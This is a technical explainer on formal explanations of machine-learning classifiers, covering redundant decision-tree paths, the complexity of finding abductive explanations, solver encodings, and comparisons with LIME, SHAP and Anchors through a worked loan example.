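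Settling for a precision below 100% doesn't make the problem easier. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a smallest set stays hard for any fixed level of precision, and *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the hardness to approximating its size. It even becomes hard to find a set that reaches the required precision but contains no smaller set that does. The simple recipe works at 100% because fixing more features can't break a guarantee, but below 100%, fixing more features can lower the precision. The loan tree approves three of the eight possible applicants but only one of the four who have an outstanding loan, so fixing that feature alone lowers the share of approvals from 37.5% to 25%.

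### Why a better tree doesn't solve the problem

One might blame the idle conditions on a badly built tree. Izza and colleagues proved that for some classifiers, no tree can avoid them. Their example is the function that gives "yes" if at least one of $m$ features is "yes":

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_m) = x_1 \vee x_2 \vee \dots \vee x_m$$

Suppose a lender sends an application to a human if it shows any of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" sends the application to a human and a "no" leaves nine signs to test in the same way. The tree is therefore a chain, and its longest path to human review consists of nine "no" answers followed by a "yes". This path has ten conditions, but the last one is a complete explanation by itself. With $m$ features, the path is $m$ times as long as the explanation.

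Only one of the 1,024 possible applications follows this longest path, so the theorem alone gives little indication of how common the problem is. But the shorter paths to "yes" also have redundant conditions, except the one that ends after the first question. Together, the paths with redundant conditions cover 511 of the 1,024 applications.

Izza and colleagues also describe the trees that have no redundant paths. In such a tree, no condition can be dropped from a path without losing the guarantee of its prediction. Since every input follows exactly one path, no input can satisfy the conditions of two paths. These requirements are restrictive, and no tree that makes the same decisions as the loan tree can meet them. Two minimal combinations guarantee approval: "income verified, no loan" and "income verified, guarantor". A tree without redundancy would need a path for each, because neither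 covers everyone the loan tree approves. But an applicant with a verified income, a guarantor and no loan fits both combinations, so they would have to follow two paths at once, which is impossible.

Changing the order of the questions only moves the idle condition to another applicant's path. If the tree tests for a guarantor before a loan, the approved applicant's path has only two conditions. But an applicant with a verified income, no loan and no guarantor now has a path of three conditions, and the condition about the guarantor is idle.

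### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues tested 67 public datasets with two programs that learn trees. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool that aims at readable trees, and the researchers limited it to six questions per path. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older program, which they ran with pruning to keep the trees small. The averages were:

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
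| Redundant paths | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of the feature space they cover | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Time to remove idle conditions, per tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

Removing the idle conditions took little time compared with the 70 seconds that IAI needed on average to learn a tree. With ITI, which learns a tree in about 0.1 seconds on average, the removal took longer than the learning, but typically still less than a second. Walking through the tree and solving the Horn clauses were about equally fast, and most explanations took a few milliseconds.

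The share of redundant paths varied widely between datasets. On a car evaluation dataset, 19 of the 22 paths in the IAI tree were redundant, and they covered 89% of the feature space. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the tree classified every test case correctly, but 16 of its 20 paths were redundant. On handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths were redundant. The number of classes may be part of the reason. A condition is idle if changing the feature's value never leads to another class, and this is less likely with ten classes than with two.

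The coverage figures refer to all combinations of feature values, including those that never occur, so the share of real cases that follow a redundant path could be higher or lower. A path also counts as redundant even if only one of its conditions is idle. For many datasets, on average only 20% to 25% of the features in the IAI trees' redundant paths were idle, which is one condition in a path of five.

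Idle conditions matter more in deep trees. For a dataset on thyroid disease, ITI learned a tree with a path of 40 tests, but the explanations for that path have only five or six features. Part of this gap arises because ITI often tests a feature several times on a path, for example with different thresholds, while an explanation counts it once. In another tree, a path of ten tests had 39 abductive explanations, none with more than four features.

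Izza and colleagues also examined 24 trees used as examples in textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every tree had at least one redundant path. One tree has the same shape as the loan tree and predicts whether a user will read or skip a message. A medical tree had 13 redundant paths out of 20, and they warn that redundant conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

Optimal sparse trees are a stronger test, because the programs that learn them search for the best trade-off between accuracy and a small number of leaves. In published examples from two such programs, OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. These examples show that making a tree as small as possible doesn't remove redundancy, but four trees with five to nine paths each are too few to show how common it is in such trees generally. One of the four, which classifies finished tic-tac-toe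 boards, has a path with conditions on five squares, although an X in each of the two right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the class.

### The defense of readable trees

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations. They measured the length of explanations and did not test what people understand. Someone who can see the whole loan tree can work out that the loan is idle, and some advocates of trees value being able to see the whole model in this way.

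Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent advocate of readable models for important decisions. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), she and her co-authors accept the finding about idle conditions but still regard trees as interpretable. They attribute the problem to the order of the questions. A tree represents a classifier together with one way of evaluating it, and other trees may represent the same classifier equally well. They call two trees predictively equivalent if, for every input, both give the same class.

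Their remedy is to replace the tree with a formula that has no order. They collect all paths to a class, join them with "or", and simplify the result with the Quine-McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s that finds a shortest formula of this kind. The loan tree becomes:

- Approve if the income is verified and there is no loan, or if the income is verified and there is a guarantor.
- Refuse if the income is unverified, or if there is a loan and no guarantor.

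Each part of the formula that an applicant satisfies is an abductive explanation of the decision. So after simplifying the tree once, one can read off an explanation for any applicant, and the formula still shows the whole classifier. For some trees, the shortest formula omits some explanations. In those cases, McTavish and colleagues use a longer formula that lists every minimal combination.

The formula also helps when information is missing. Suppose the lender has no income record for an applicant who has a loan and no guarantor. The tree asks about income first, so anyone following it gets stuck there, although the formula shows that refusal is certain. McTavish and colleagues removed half of the feature values at random from four datasets. The formulas then determined the prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the tree did.

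Equivalent trees turned out to be common. For a dataset on reoffending, the researchers collected all trees with at most three questions per path that were nearly as good as the best one. They found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 different classifiers. Some measures of a feature's importance depend on which equivalent tree one uses. If a classifier outputs "yes" only when two features are both "yes", a common measure can give either feature twice the importance of the other, depending on which question comes first. LIME and SHAP don't have this problem, because they use only the classifier's outputs.

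### The 2025 dispute over minimal formulas

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree that equivalent trees are worth detecting, but object to McTavish and colleagues' method, mainly because it takes too much computation. The Quine-McCluskey method first lists every minimal combination of conditions that guarantees a class, and the trees built from pairs of features have exponentially many such combinations. The software that McTavish and colleagues used took 40 seconds for one of these trees with 33 nodes and 46 minutes for one with 39. With 45 nodes, it had not finished after 150,000 seconds (more than 41 hours).

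None of the tasks requires the formula. Walking through the tree is enough to find an explanation. The same kind of check shows whether the known values of an incomplete input guarantee a class, because they do so exactly when they form a sufficient set. To test whether two trees are equivalent, one can compare each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different class. The trees are equivalent exactly when no input can follow both paths in any of these pairs. This test took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes.

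Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also question whether the comparison of formulas is always correct. A classifier can have several shortest formulas, so two equivalent trees could get different ones and look like different classifiers. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by sorting the input and requiring the program to always make the same choices. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that the proof is correct under these conditions. The remaining doubt is whether the software meets the second condition. McTavish and colleagues replied that they had inspected and tested its code, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that this is not a formal guarantee.

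The timing results come from trees designed to be difficult. McTavish and colleagues mostly worked with trees that have at most three questions per path, and so at most eight leaves, and they expect small trees to perform well on noisy data. For such trees, the formula is quick to compute and useful to read. But larger trees occur in practice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease that has 161 nodes and 20 numerical features, and they expect the formula method to fail at that size. Walking through such a tree to explain a single prediction would still be quick.

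## Which other classifiers allow formal explanations, and at what cost

The procedure that frees one feature at a time works for any classifier with an exact description. Each step checks whether the prediction can still change while some features stay fixed. This check takes only a sum for a linear classifier and a walk from the root for a tree, but it can take much longer for other classifiers.

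### The condition for a fast explanation

Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, worked out when finding one explanation takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the classifier's size. They studied families of two-class classifiers in which fixing the values of some features gives another member of the family. For example, fixing the payment record in the loan classifier leaves a linear classifier with three features. For such a family, explaining an approval takes polynomial time exactly when deciding whether a classifier approves every input does too.

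For $n$ features, the recipe uses $n$ tests. Each test checks whether a set of features is sufficient, which holds if the classifier approves every input with those features fixed. Conversely, a fast method for finding explanations would also decide whether a classifier approves every input. If the classifier does, the empty set is the only abductive explanation of any approval, because every other set contains unnecessary features. The method would therefore return the empty set exactly when the classifier approves everything.

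Explaining a refusal requires the opposite test, whether the classifier refuses every input, and this can be much easier or harder than the test for approvals. Suppose a lender approves anyone who satisfies at least one of several rules, some of which require a "yes" where others require a "no". Refusals are easy to explain because it is quick to check whether the fixed features violate every rule. Approvals are hard to explain because they require deciding whether the rules together cover every remaining combination, which is coNP-complete.

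When a classifier compares a score $f(\mathbf{x})$ with a threshold $t$, the two tests become:

$$\text{approval certain: } \min f(\mathbf{x}) > t \qquad \text{refusal certain: } \max f(\mathbf{x}) \leq t$$

Linear scores are easy to both minimize and maximize. Submodular scores, which have diminishing returns, are easy to minimize but hard to maximize, so only their approvals are easy to explain in general. Contrastive explanations are easy for the same families of classifiers as abductive ones, since both depend on the same test.

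### Monotonic classifiers

A classifier is monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. Lenders and employers may want this property so that a better-qualified applicant never does worse. Developers can build even neural networks that have it.

The test evaluates the classifier twice, once with all free features at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. If both evaluations give the same class, so does every combination of values in between. Marques-Silva explains a classifier that predicts a grade from four marks between 0 and 10, called Q, X, H and R. A student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 gets an A.

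| Mark freed | Grade with free marks at 0 | Grade with free marks at 10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | C | A | fix Q again |
| X | E | A | fix X again |
| H | A | A | H stays free |
| R | A | A | R stays free |

The explanation is that Q and X are both 10. The procedure does not require access to the classifier's internals, so anyone who can query the classifier and knows that it is monotonic can compute an explanation.

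### Decision graphs and nearest neighbors

A decision graph is like a decision tree, except that its branches can merge again. Suppose a lender requires at least eleven "yes" answers out of twenty. A tree for this rule has 352,716 leaves. In a graph, all paths with the same counts of "yes" and "no" answers can lead to the same node, so the graph needs only 110 question nodes.

The walk that explains a tree also works for a graph if no path tests the same feature twice, and it still visits each node at most once. If a path did repeat a feature, the walk could treat a free feature as "yes" at one node and "no" at another, and follow a path that no real input can take.

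A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the class of the most similar one. Suppose it measures similarity by counting the features on which two inputs differ. To test whether the prediction can change, we can copy the values of each stored example of another class into the free features, one example at a time. No other values would bring that example closer relative to its rivals, because a copied value adds to the distance of any rival that differs on that feature and doesn't affect which is closer when the two agree. If none of the copies changes the class, no other values will, so the condition of Cooper and Marques-Silva holds. When several neighbors vote on the class, copying a single example is not enough.

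### Why a smallest explanation can still be hard to find

Barceló and colleagues proved that a smallest explanation is easy to find for linear classifiers but NP-hard for decision trees. This is surprising because checking whether a set of features is sufficient is fast for both.

For a linear classifier, one has to check only one set of features of each size, the one with the largest drops. A tree can require checking more sets because no single ranking of its features works. Fixing a feature in a tree blocks particular leaves, and a feature that blocks ten leaves of another class is useless if the other fixed features already block the same ten.

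Smallest explanations are hard to find for monotonic classifiers, as they are for trees. For example, a classifier could have a yes/no feature for each point in a network and output "yes" if every link has a "yes" on at least one end. This classifier is monotonic, and a smallest explanation of the all-"yes" input is a smallest set of points that touches every link, which is NP-hard to find.

Smallest explanations are also hard to find for nearest-neighbor classifiers. Suppose each feature stands for a point, and the classifier stores one example labeled "yes" in which every feature is "yes". For each link, it also stores an example labeled "no" in which only the link's two ends are "no". Ties go to "yes". To guarantee the class of the all-"yes" input, an explanation must fix at least one end of every link, because otherwise the free features could be set to match one of the "no" examples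 exactly. A smallest explanation is again a smallest set of points that touches every link.

Explaining even a linear classifier's decisions becomes hard if the request changes slightly. A lender might want to give an applicant two explanations that have little in common. Cooper and Marques-Silva proved that finding two explanations that differ in at least a given number of features is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

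### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation, which happens exactly when changing that feature alone can change the class. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) point out in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that this is easy to check even for a neural network if the feature has few possible values, because one can try them all. A numerical feature has too many values for this, but a tree compares it with only a few thresholds, so it is enough to try one value from each interval these thresholds define.

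Relevance is harder to decide. For a tree, the list of contrastive explanations is always short enough to write out and search for the feature. In a graph, many paths can lead to the same leaf, so the list can become exponentially long. Huang and colleagues proved that deciding relevance is NP-hard for graphs that test each feature at most once per path, and also for monotonic classifiers. According to Capdevielle and Cifuentes, the complexity is still unknown for graphs in which all paths also test features in the same order.

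For monotonic classifiers, Huang and colleagues test whether a feature is relevant by using a solver to generate candidate sets that contain it. The loan classifier is monotonic, so the method can test whether the age of the account, $d$, is relevant to the approval. The solver might first generate $\{a, d\}$. This set is not sufficient, so every later candidate must include $b$ or $c$. The next candidate might be $\{a, b, d\}$, which is sufficient but remains so without $d$, so no later candidate may contain both $a$ and $b$. After a few more rounds, no candidates are left, which proves that $d$ is irrelevant.

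### The costs compared

Some common classifiers do not meet the condition for a fast explanation. A decision list tries its rules in order until one applies. A decision set has unordered rules and a default class. A random forest chooses a class by a vote among its decision trees. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) proved in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that finding even one explanation is hard for lists and sets with short rules, and for forests with tiny trees.

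In the table, "fast" means polynomial time. "Hard" means NP-hard or coNP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. "Very hard" means that this is true even if each call to a solver is instant. The table has no column for necessity because the check above is fast for every row if the features have few values.

| Classifier | One explanation | A smallest explanation | Relevance of a feature |
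|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, naive Bayes | fast: Marques-Silva and colleagues | fast: Marques-Silva and colleagues | hard: *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* |
| Decision tree | fast: Izza and colleagues | hard: Barceló and colleagues | fast: Capdevielle and Cifuentes |
| Decision graph | fast: Marques-Silva | hard: Ordyniak and colleagues | hard: Huang and colleagues |
| Monotonic | fast: Marques-Silva | hard: network argument above | hard: Huang and colleagues |
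| Single nearest neighbor | fast: condition of Cooper and Marques-Silva | hard: network argument above | at most one solver call: Huang and colleagues |
| Decision list or set | hard: Ordyniak and colleagues | hard: Ordyniak and colleagues | very hard: Marques-Silva |
| Random forest | hard: Ordyniak and colleagues | hard: Ordyniak and colleagues | very hard: Marques-Silva |
| Boosted trees | hard: Marques-Silva | hard: Marques-Silva | very hard: Marques-Silva |
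| Neural network | hard: Marques-Silva | hard: Marques-Silva | very hard: Marques-Silva |

### When the hard cases become manageable

"Hard" describes the worst case over all classifiers of a type. Ordyniak and colleagues asked which quantities must be small for the problem to be manageable.

For a single tree, one such quantity is the size of the explanation. An algorithm can try every set of up to $k$ features, walking through the tree once for each set. With 50 features, there are 19,600 sets of three but almost 16 million sets of six. Ordyniak and colleagues proved a result implying that $k$ probably can't be kept out of the exponent of the running time, so this approach only suits very short explanations.

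Formal explanations of a random forest can be computed efficiently only if the number of trees and their size are both small. Limiting only the size doesn't help, because many tiny trees together can express a hard problem. It helps somewhat to limit only the number of trees, but the exponent in the running time grows with that number. Forests often have a hundred trees or more, so these results cover few of the forests used in practice.

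Explanations for decision lists and sets can be found efficiently when there are few rules, but keeping the rules short does not guarantee this. Contrastive explanations are easier to find. If each rule has at most $a$ conditions, finding one with at most $k$ features takes time proportional to $a^k$ times the square of the list's size. With three conditions per rule and four features, $a^k$ is only 81.

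For a group of decision graphs that vote, computing explanations is manageable if the graphs are few and narrow and all ask about the features in the same order. If each graph uses its own order, computing explanations is hard even when the number of graphs and their width are fixed.

Many of the positive results rely on a general theorem about logical circuits. It guarantees that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier once the chosen quantities are fixed, but the constant factor may be enormous. These results show where a fast method could exist, but don't provide a practical program.

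### A query language for explanations

So far, each of these questions has had its own algorithm. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language in which users state what kind of explanation they want, much as they would query a database. The language is for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes.

An earlier language, FOIL, can't express "a smallest abductive explanation", even for decision trees, and some of the queries it can express are extremely hard to answer for trees. EXPLAINER adds a way to compare how many features two partial inputs specify, which makes "smallest" expressible. It also restricts how users can combine conditions, which limits the computation needed to answer a query.

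The amount of computation again depends on whether one can quickly decide if fixing some features forces a "yes" or a "no". This is possible for trees and some kinds of logical circuits, but not in general for random forests and neural networks. Where it is possible, a fixed number of solver calls answers any given yes/no query, such as whether a feature is relevant. Queries in a related language, Opt-FOIL, compute the explanations themselves, including smallest ones, with a number of calls that grows polynomially.

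### How solvers handle the hard families

For the hard families, a solver has to search for an input that keeps the fixed values but gets another class. The type of solver depends on the classifier.

SAT solvers work with yes/no variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", which suits decision lists. Suppose a lender uses these rules:

1. If the applicant has unpaid debts, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a guarantor, approve.
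3. Otherwise, if there is no permanent job, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

An applicant with a permanent job, no debts and no guarantor gets approval. The decision changes only if rule 1 applies, or if rule 3 applies and rule 2 doesn't:

$$\text{debts} \vee (\neg\,\text{job} \wedge \neg\,\text{guarantor})$$

If we fix "no debts" and "permanent job", nothing can make this formula true, so the two features are sufficient. If we fix only "no debts", the solver finds an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor. Marques-Silva describes this translation for lists of any length and notes that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

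For random forests, the formula describes the paths through each tree and counts the votes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits this encoding to Izza and Marques-Silva. By 2022, the encoding could be used to explain forests with thousands of nodes, a size Marques-Silva considered typical of practical use. It requires that the trees vote, because yes/no variables alone are not enough if the forest combines their outputs in another way.

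Boosted trees add up numbers, so their constraints need a solver that combines logic with arithmetic, such as an SMT solver. For each path in a tree, Chagas and colleagues give the solver a rule that sets the tree's output to the leaf's value if the input meets the path's conditions. Another rule adds up the outputs. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for the best solution instead of any solution, can keep some features fixed and search for the input that gives a rival class its largest lead. If even that input doesn't change the class, the fixed features are sufficient. According to *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024), the SMT and MaxSAT approaches are both faster on tree ensembles than Anchor, which only samples.

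For neural networks, the usual choice is mixed-integer programming, which combines linear equations with on/off variables. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Marques-Silva gives an example with a single unit and two yes/no features:

$$x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 = t - s, \qquad t, s \geq 0$$

An on/off variable forces either $t$ or $s$ to be zero, so $t$ is the unit's output. The network predicts "yes" if $t$ is positive. For the input $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, fixing only $x_1$ keeps the left side at 0.5 or more, so the prediction stays "yes". Fixing only $x_2$ allows the left side to fall to −0.5, which changes the class. The explanation is therefore $x_1$ alone.

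Each neuron in a neural network adds an on/off variable, which can double the number of combinations. In 2022, Marques-Silva put the practical limit for formal explanations at a few tens of neurons.

When a SAT solver finds no counterexample, it can output a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. Iser regards this as a major advantage for high-risk uses, since nobody has to trust the solver. But the proof only covers the formula, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake in translating the classifier into that formula.

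### The largest networks explained so far

Work from 2025 and 2026 has gone far beyond networks with tens of neurons, partly by weakening the guarantee. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents FAVEX, an algorithm that handles image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons. FAVEX computes *robust* explanations, which guarantee the prediction only against small changes to the free features, such as slightly lighter or darker pixels. An abductive explanation would guarantee the prediction for any values of these pixels.

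For networks this large, the programs that verify them often can't determine whether a feature matters. The paper therefore also defines a kind of explanation that allows for this limit and treats undecided features separately. The large networks in its tests were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. The method covers feedforward ReLU networks, and other architectures would first need better verifiers.

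*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses quick bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant features without testing them one by one in a fixed order. Because the bounds are cautious, every discarded feature is unnecessary, but some unnecessary features may remain. *FAME* therefore also estimates how far the result could be from a minimal explanation. On medium-sized and large networks, it was faster than an earlier method, VERIX+, and gave smaller explanations.

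### Access to the classifier

Unlike LIME and SHAP, nearly all of these methods need access to the classifier's weights, branches, rules or stored examples. A bank can compute abductive explanations for its own model, but a customer or journalist who can only submit applications usually can't.

Querying a classifier can refute a claimed explanation, since one counterexample is enough. But proving an explanation correct for an arbitrary classifier would require trying every combination of the features it leaves free, and 30 yes/no features have more than a billion combinations. Monotonic classifiers are an exception, because two queries are enough for each check. For any classifier, one can also find the necessary features without trying every combination, by changing one feature at a time.

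### Explaining a substitute

If a classifier's internals are inaccessible, or it is too large for a solver, one can train a simpler model to imitate it and explain that model instead. Asteryx, a tool Iser describes, samples inputs near the instance, records the classifier's outputs, trains a random forest on them and computes exact explanations of the forest.

The guarantee then covers only the substitute. Suppose someone imitates the linear loan classifier with a one-question tree that approves everyone who has never missed a payment. The tree agrees with the original on 12 of the 16 possible applicants. Its explanation for the approved applicant is the clean payment record, which has a precision of 100% for the tree but, as calculated earlier, only 75% for the original classifier.

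High overall agreement doesn't rule this out, because the disagreements may be concentrated where the explanation applies. If the substitute is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the feature space and the explanation covers a share $p$, the explanation's precision for the original classifier can be as low as $1 - \varepsilon/p$. For example, an explanation with five yes/no features covers 1/32 of the space, so if the substitute is wrong on 1% of inputs, the precision could be as low as 68%. If the substitute was trained only on inputs near the instance, its error on the whole space is usually unknown, so one can't calculate even this lower limit.

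An exact translation, such as Shih and colleagues' decision diagrams, avoids the problem, because a guarantee for the diagram also holds for the classifier. But these diagrams can be exponentially large, and Marques-Silva notes that they often are in practice.

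## Running LIME and SHAP on the same classifiers

Someone who can only submit applications to a lender can still run LIME, Anchors and the general version of SHAP. SHAP also has versions for linear scores and trees that use the weights or branches directly and need no sampling.

### LIME fits a linear model to nearby inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works as follows:

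1. Describe the instance with yes/no features that a person can understand, such as whether a word occurs in a text.
2. Create altered copies of the instance by switching off random selections of these features.
3. Record the classifier's output for each copy, usually the probability of a class.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the instance.
5. Choose at most $K$ features and fit a linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

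The fit minimizes the weighted squared error between the classifier's output $f$ and the linear model $g$:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\big(f(\mathbf{z}) - g(\mathbf{z})\big)^2, \qquad \pi(\mathbf{z}) = \exp\!\big(-D(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z})^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

$D$ is the distance from the instance $\mathbf{x}$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weights fall. LIME chooses the features with Lasso, a type of regression that sets small coefficients to zero.

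Suppose we run LIME on the linear loan classifier, using all sixteen possible applicants with equal weights and no limit on the number of features. If LIME explains the approved applicant's score, it returns the classifier's own weights of 4, 3, 2 and 0.4, because a linear model fits a linear score perfectly.

LIME gives a different result if it explains the class, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Each coefficient is then the approval rate among applicants with a "yes" minus the rate among those with a "no". This is 0.5 (75% − 25%) for the payment record, the job and the savings, and 0 for the age of the account. The fitted model has an intercept of −0.25, so its output for the approved applicant is 1.25, although the classifier only outputs 0 or 1.

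Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the instance. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

### SHAP averages over every order of the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the instance's feature values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the expected output. This change can depend on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

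The value function $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. In the version that most software computes, these features keep the instance's values and the background distribution supplies the others:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\big[f(\mathbf{x}_S;\, \mathbf{z}_{\bar S})\big]$$

With $m$ features in total, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

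The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose each answer on the loan application is "yes" half the time, independently of the others. The average score is then 4.7. Revealing the clean payment record raises the expected score by 2, whatever else is known, because the expected contribution of that feature goes from 2 points to 4. For any linear score, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference from the average:

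$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$$

The four values are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.2. They add up to 4.7, the difference between the applicant's 9.4 points and the average.

For the class, the order matters. The classifier approves applicants who have at least two of the first three features, which is half of all applicants. The payment record changes the expected approval rate as follows:

| Position of $a$ among $a$, $b$, $c$ | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
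|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| second | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| third | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average change is 1/6. The job and the savings get 1/6 for the same reason, and the age of the account gets 0 because it never changes the rate.

We can do the same calculation for the loan tree. If each answer is again "yes" half the time, the tree approves 3/8 of applicants. For the approved applicant, the verified income gets 5/12, the guarantor 7/24 and the outstanding loan −1/12. The loan's value is negative because applicants with an outstanding loan have a lower approval rate on average, even though the loan is formally irrelevant to this applicant's approval. Researchers disagree about whether such a value is an error.

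### The output and the background change the ranking

The "half the time" assumption is only one possible background. In another, 90% of applicants have never missed a payment, 60% have a permanent job, 20% have savings and 50% have an old account, with the four features independent of each other. The classifier and the approved applicant stay the same.

| Method, output and background | Payments | Job | Savings | Account |
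|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, score, half "yes" | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, class, half "yes" | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| SHAP, score, new background | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| SHAP, class, new background | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0 |
| LIME, score, equal weights | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| LIME, class, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new background reverses the order of the first three features. A clean payment record hardly distinguishes the applicant because nearly everyone in this background has one, while few have savings. Both rankings are correct, but each compares the applicant with a different population. The abductive explanations stay the same because they don't depend on how common an applicant is.

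Baseline SHAP compares the instance with a single reference input instead of a population. If the reference applicant has a clean payment record and nothing else, the payment record gets 0, because the two applicants don't differ on it. For the class, the job and the savings then get 1/2 each.

When features depend on each other, interventional and conditional SHAP can give different values. Suppose half of all applicants have a clean record, and these are exactly the applicants with an old account. Interventional SHAP, which uses the value function above, still combines the two features as if they were independent, so the scores' SHAP values stay at 2 and 0.2. Conditional SHAP averages only over applicants who match the known features. Knowing the account's age then also reveals the payment record, so conditional SHAP splits the combined effect equally and gives each feature 1.1. When explaining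 the class instead of the score, it gives the account's age about 0.10, even though the age never affects the decision.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to make the computation easier. According to Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, popular SHAP programs typically compute interventional values. Conditional and interventional values agree when the features are independent.

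Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report these along with the attribution scores. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

### Which versions of SHAP use sampling

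With four features, there are only sixteen sets $S$, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, the general version, therefore usually samples the sets. It finds the SHAP values with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but uses different weights. A set of $s$ out of $m$ features gets the weight

$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\, s\,(m-s)}$$

With four features, the Kernel SHAP weight is 1/4 for sets of one or three and 1/8 for sets of two. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the SHAP values to sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the full set and the empty set. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the features, while Kernel SHAP gives sets that keep nearly all of them the same weight as sets that keep almost none.

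The loan class shows how much the weights matter. If the reference applicant has four "no" answers, LIME and Kernel SHAP can use the same sixteen applicants and outputs. LIME with equal weights gives the first three features 0.5 each. Kernel SHAP gives them 1/3 each, for a total of 1, which is the difference between approval and refusal.

If Kernel SHAP includes every subset of features, it has no error from sampling subsets. It still averages over a background dataset, which is often a sample of the data.

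Linear SHAP applies the formula $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$ without sampling and needs only the weights and the average of each feature. One may have to estimate these averages from data, but running the formula twice on the same averages gives the same result.

The tree algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) doesn't sample either. As it moves down the tree, it tracks the proportion of all feature sets that would lead to each leaf, without listing the sets. Its running time is proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 basic steps, however many features there are.

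"Exact" here means exact for a particular value function. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a published version of the tree algorithm does not compute the conditional SHAP values it was meant to. It also proves that, under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm can compute these values in general.

### Anchors searches for a rule

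LIME doesn't show how far from the instance its coefficients apply. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a sentiment classifier. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives the word "not" a positive influence, which would mislead someone who assumed "not" has the same influence in a sentence containing "not good".

For the first sentence, Anchors, the method behind the faulty rule for the pit viper, returns the condition that both "not" and "bad" occur. The aim is a rule whose precision is at least a chosen level $\tau$, such as 95%. Since the true precision is usually too costly to compute, Anchors guarantees it only with high probability:

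$$P\big(\text{precision}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The basic Anchors search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each feature of the instance. For each candidate rule, it samples matching inputs and estimates the rule's precision, which is how often the classifier gives those inputs the same class as the instance. To save queries, it samples mostly from candidates that could still turn out to be best. It keeps the best candidate and adds another feature, repeating until the precision is high enough at the required confidence level. Among rules that are precise enough, Anchors favors those with higher coverage, which match more inputs from the sampling distribution.

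For the approved loan applicant, suppose again that each answer is "yes" half the time. The empty rule has a precision of 50%. Adding any one of the payment record, the job or the savings raises it to 75%, and adding any two raises it to 100%. So with $\tau$ at 95%, the search finds one of the abductive explanations.

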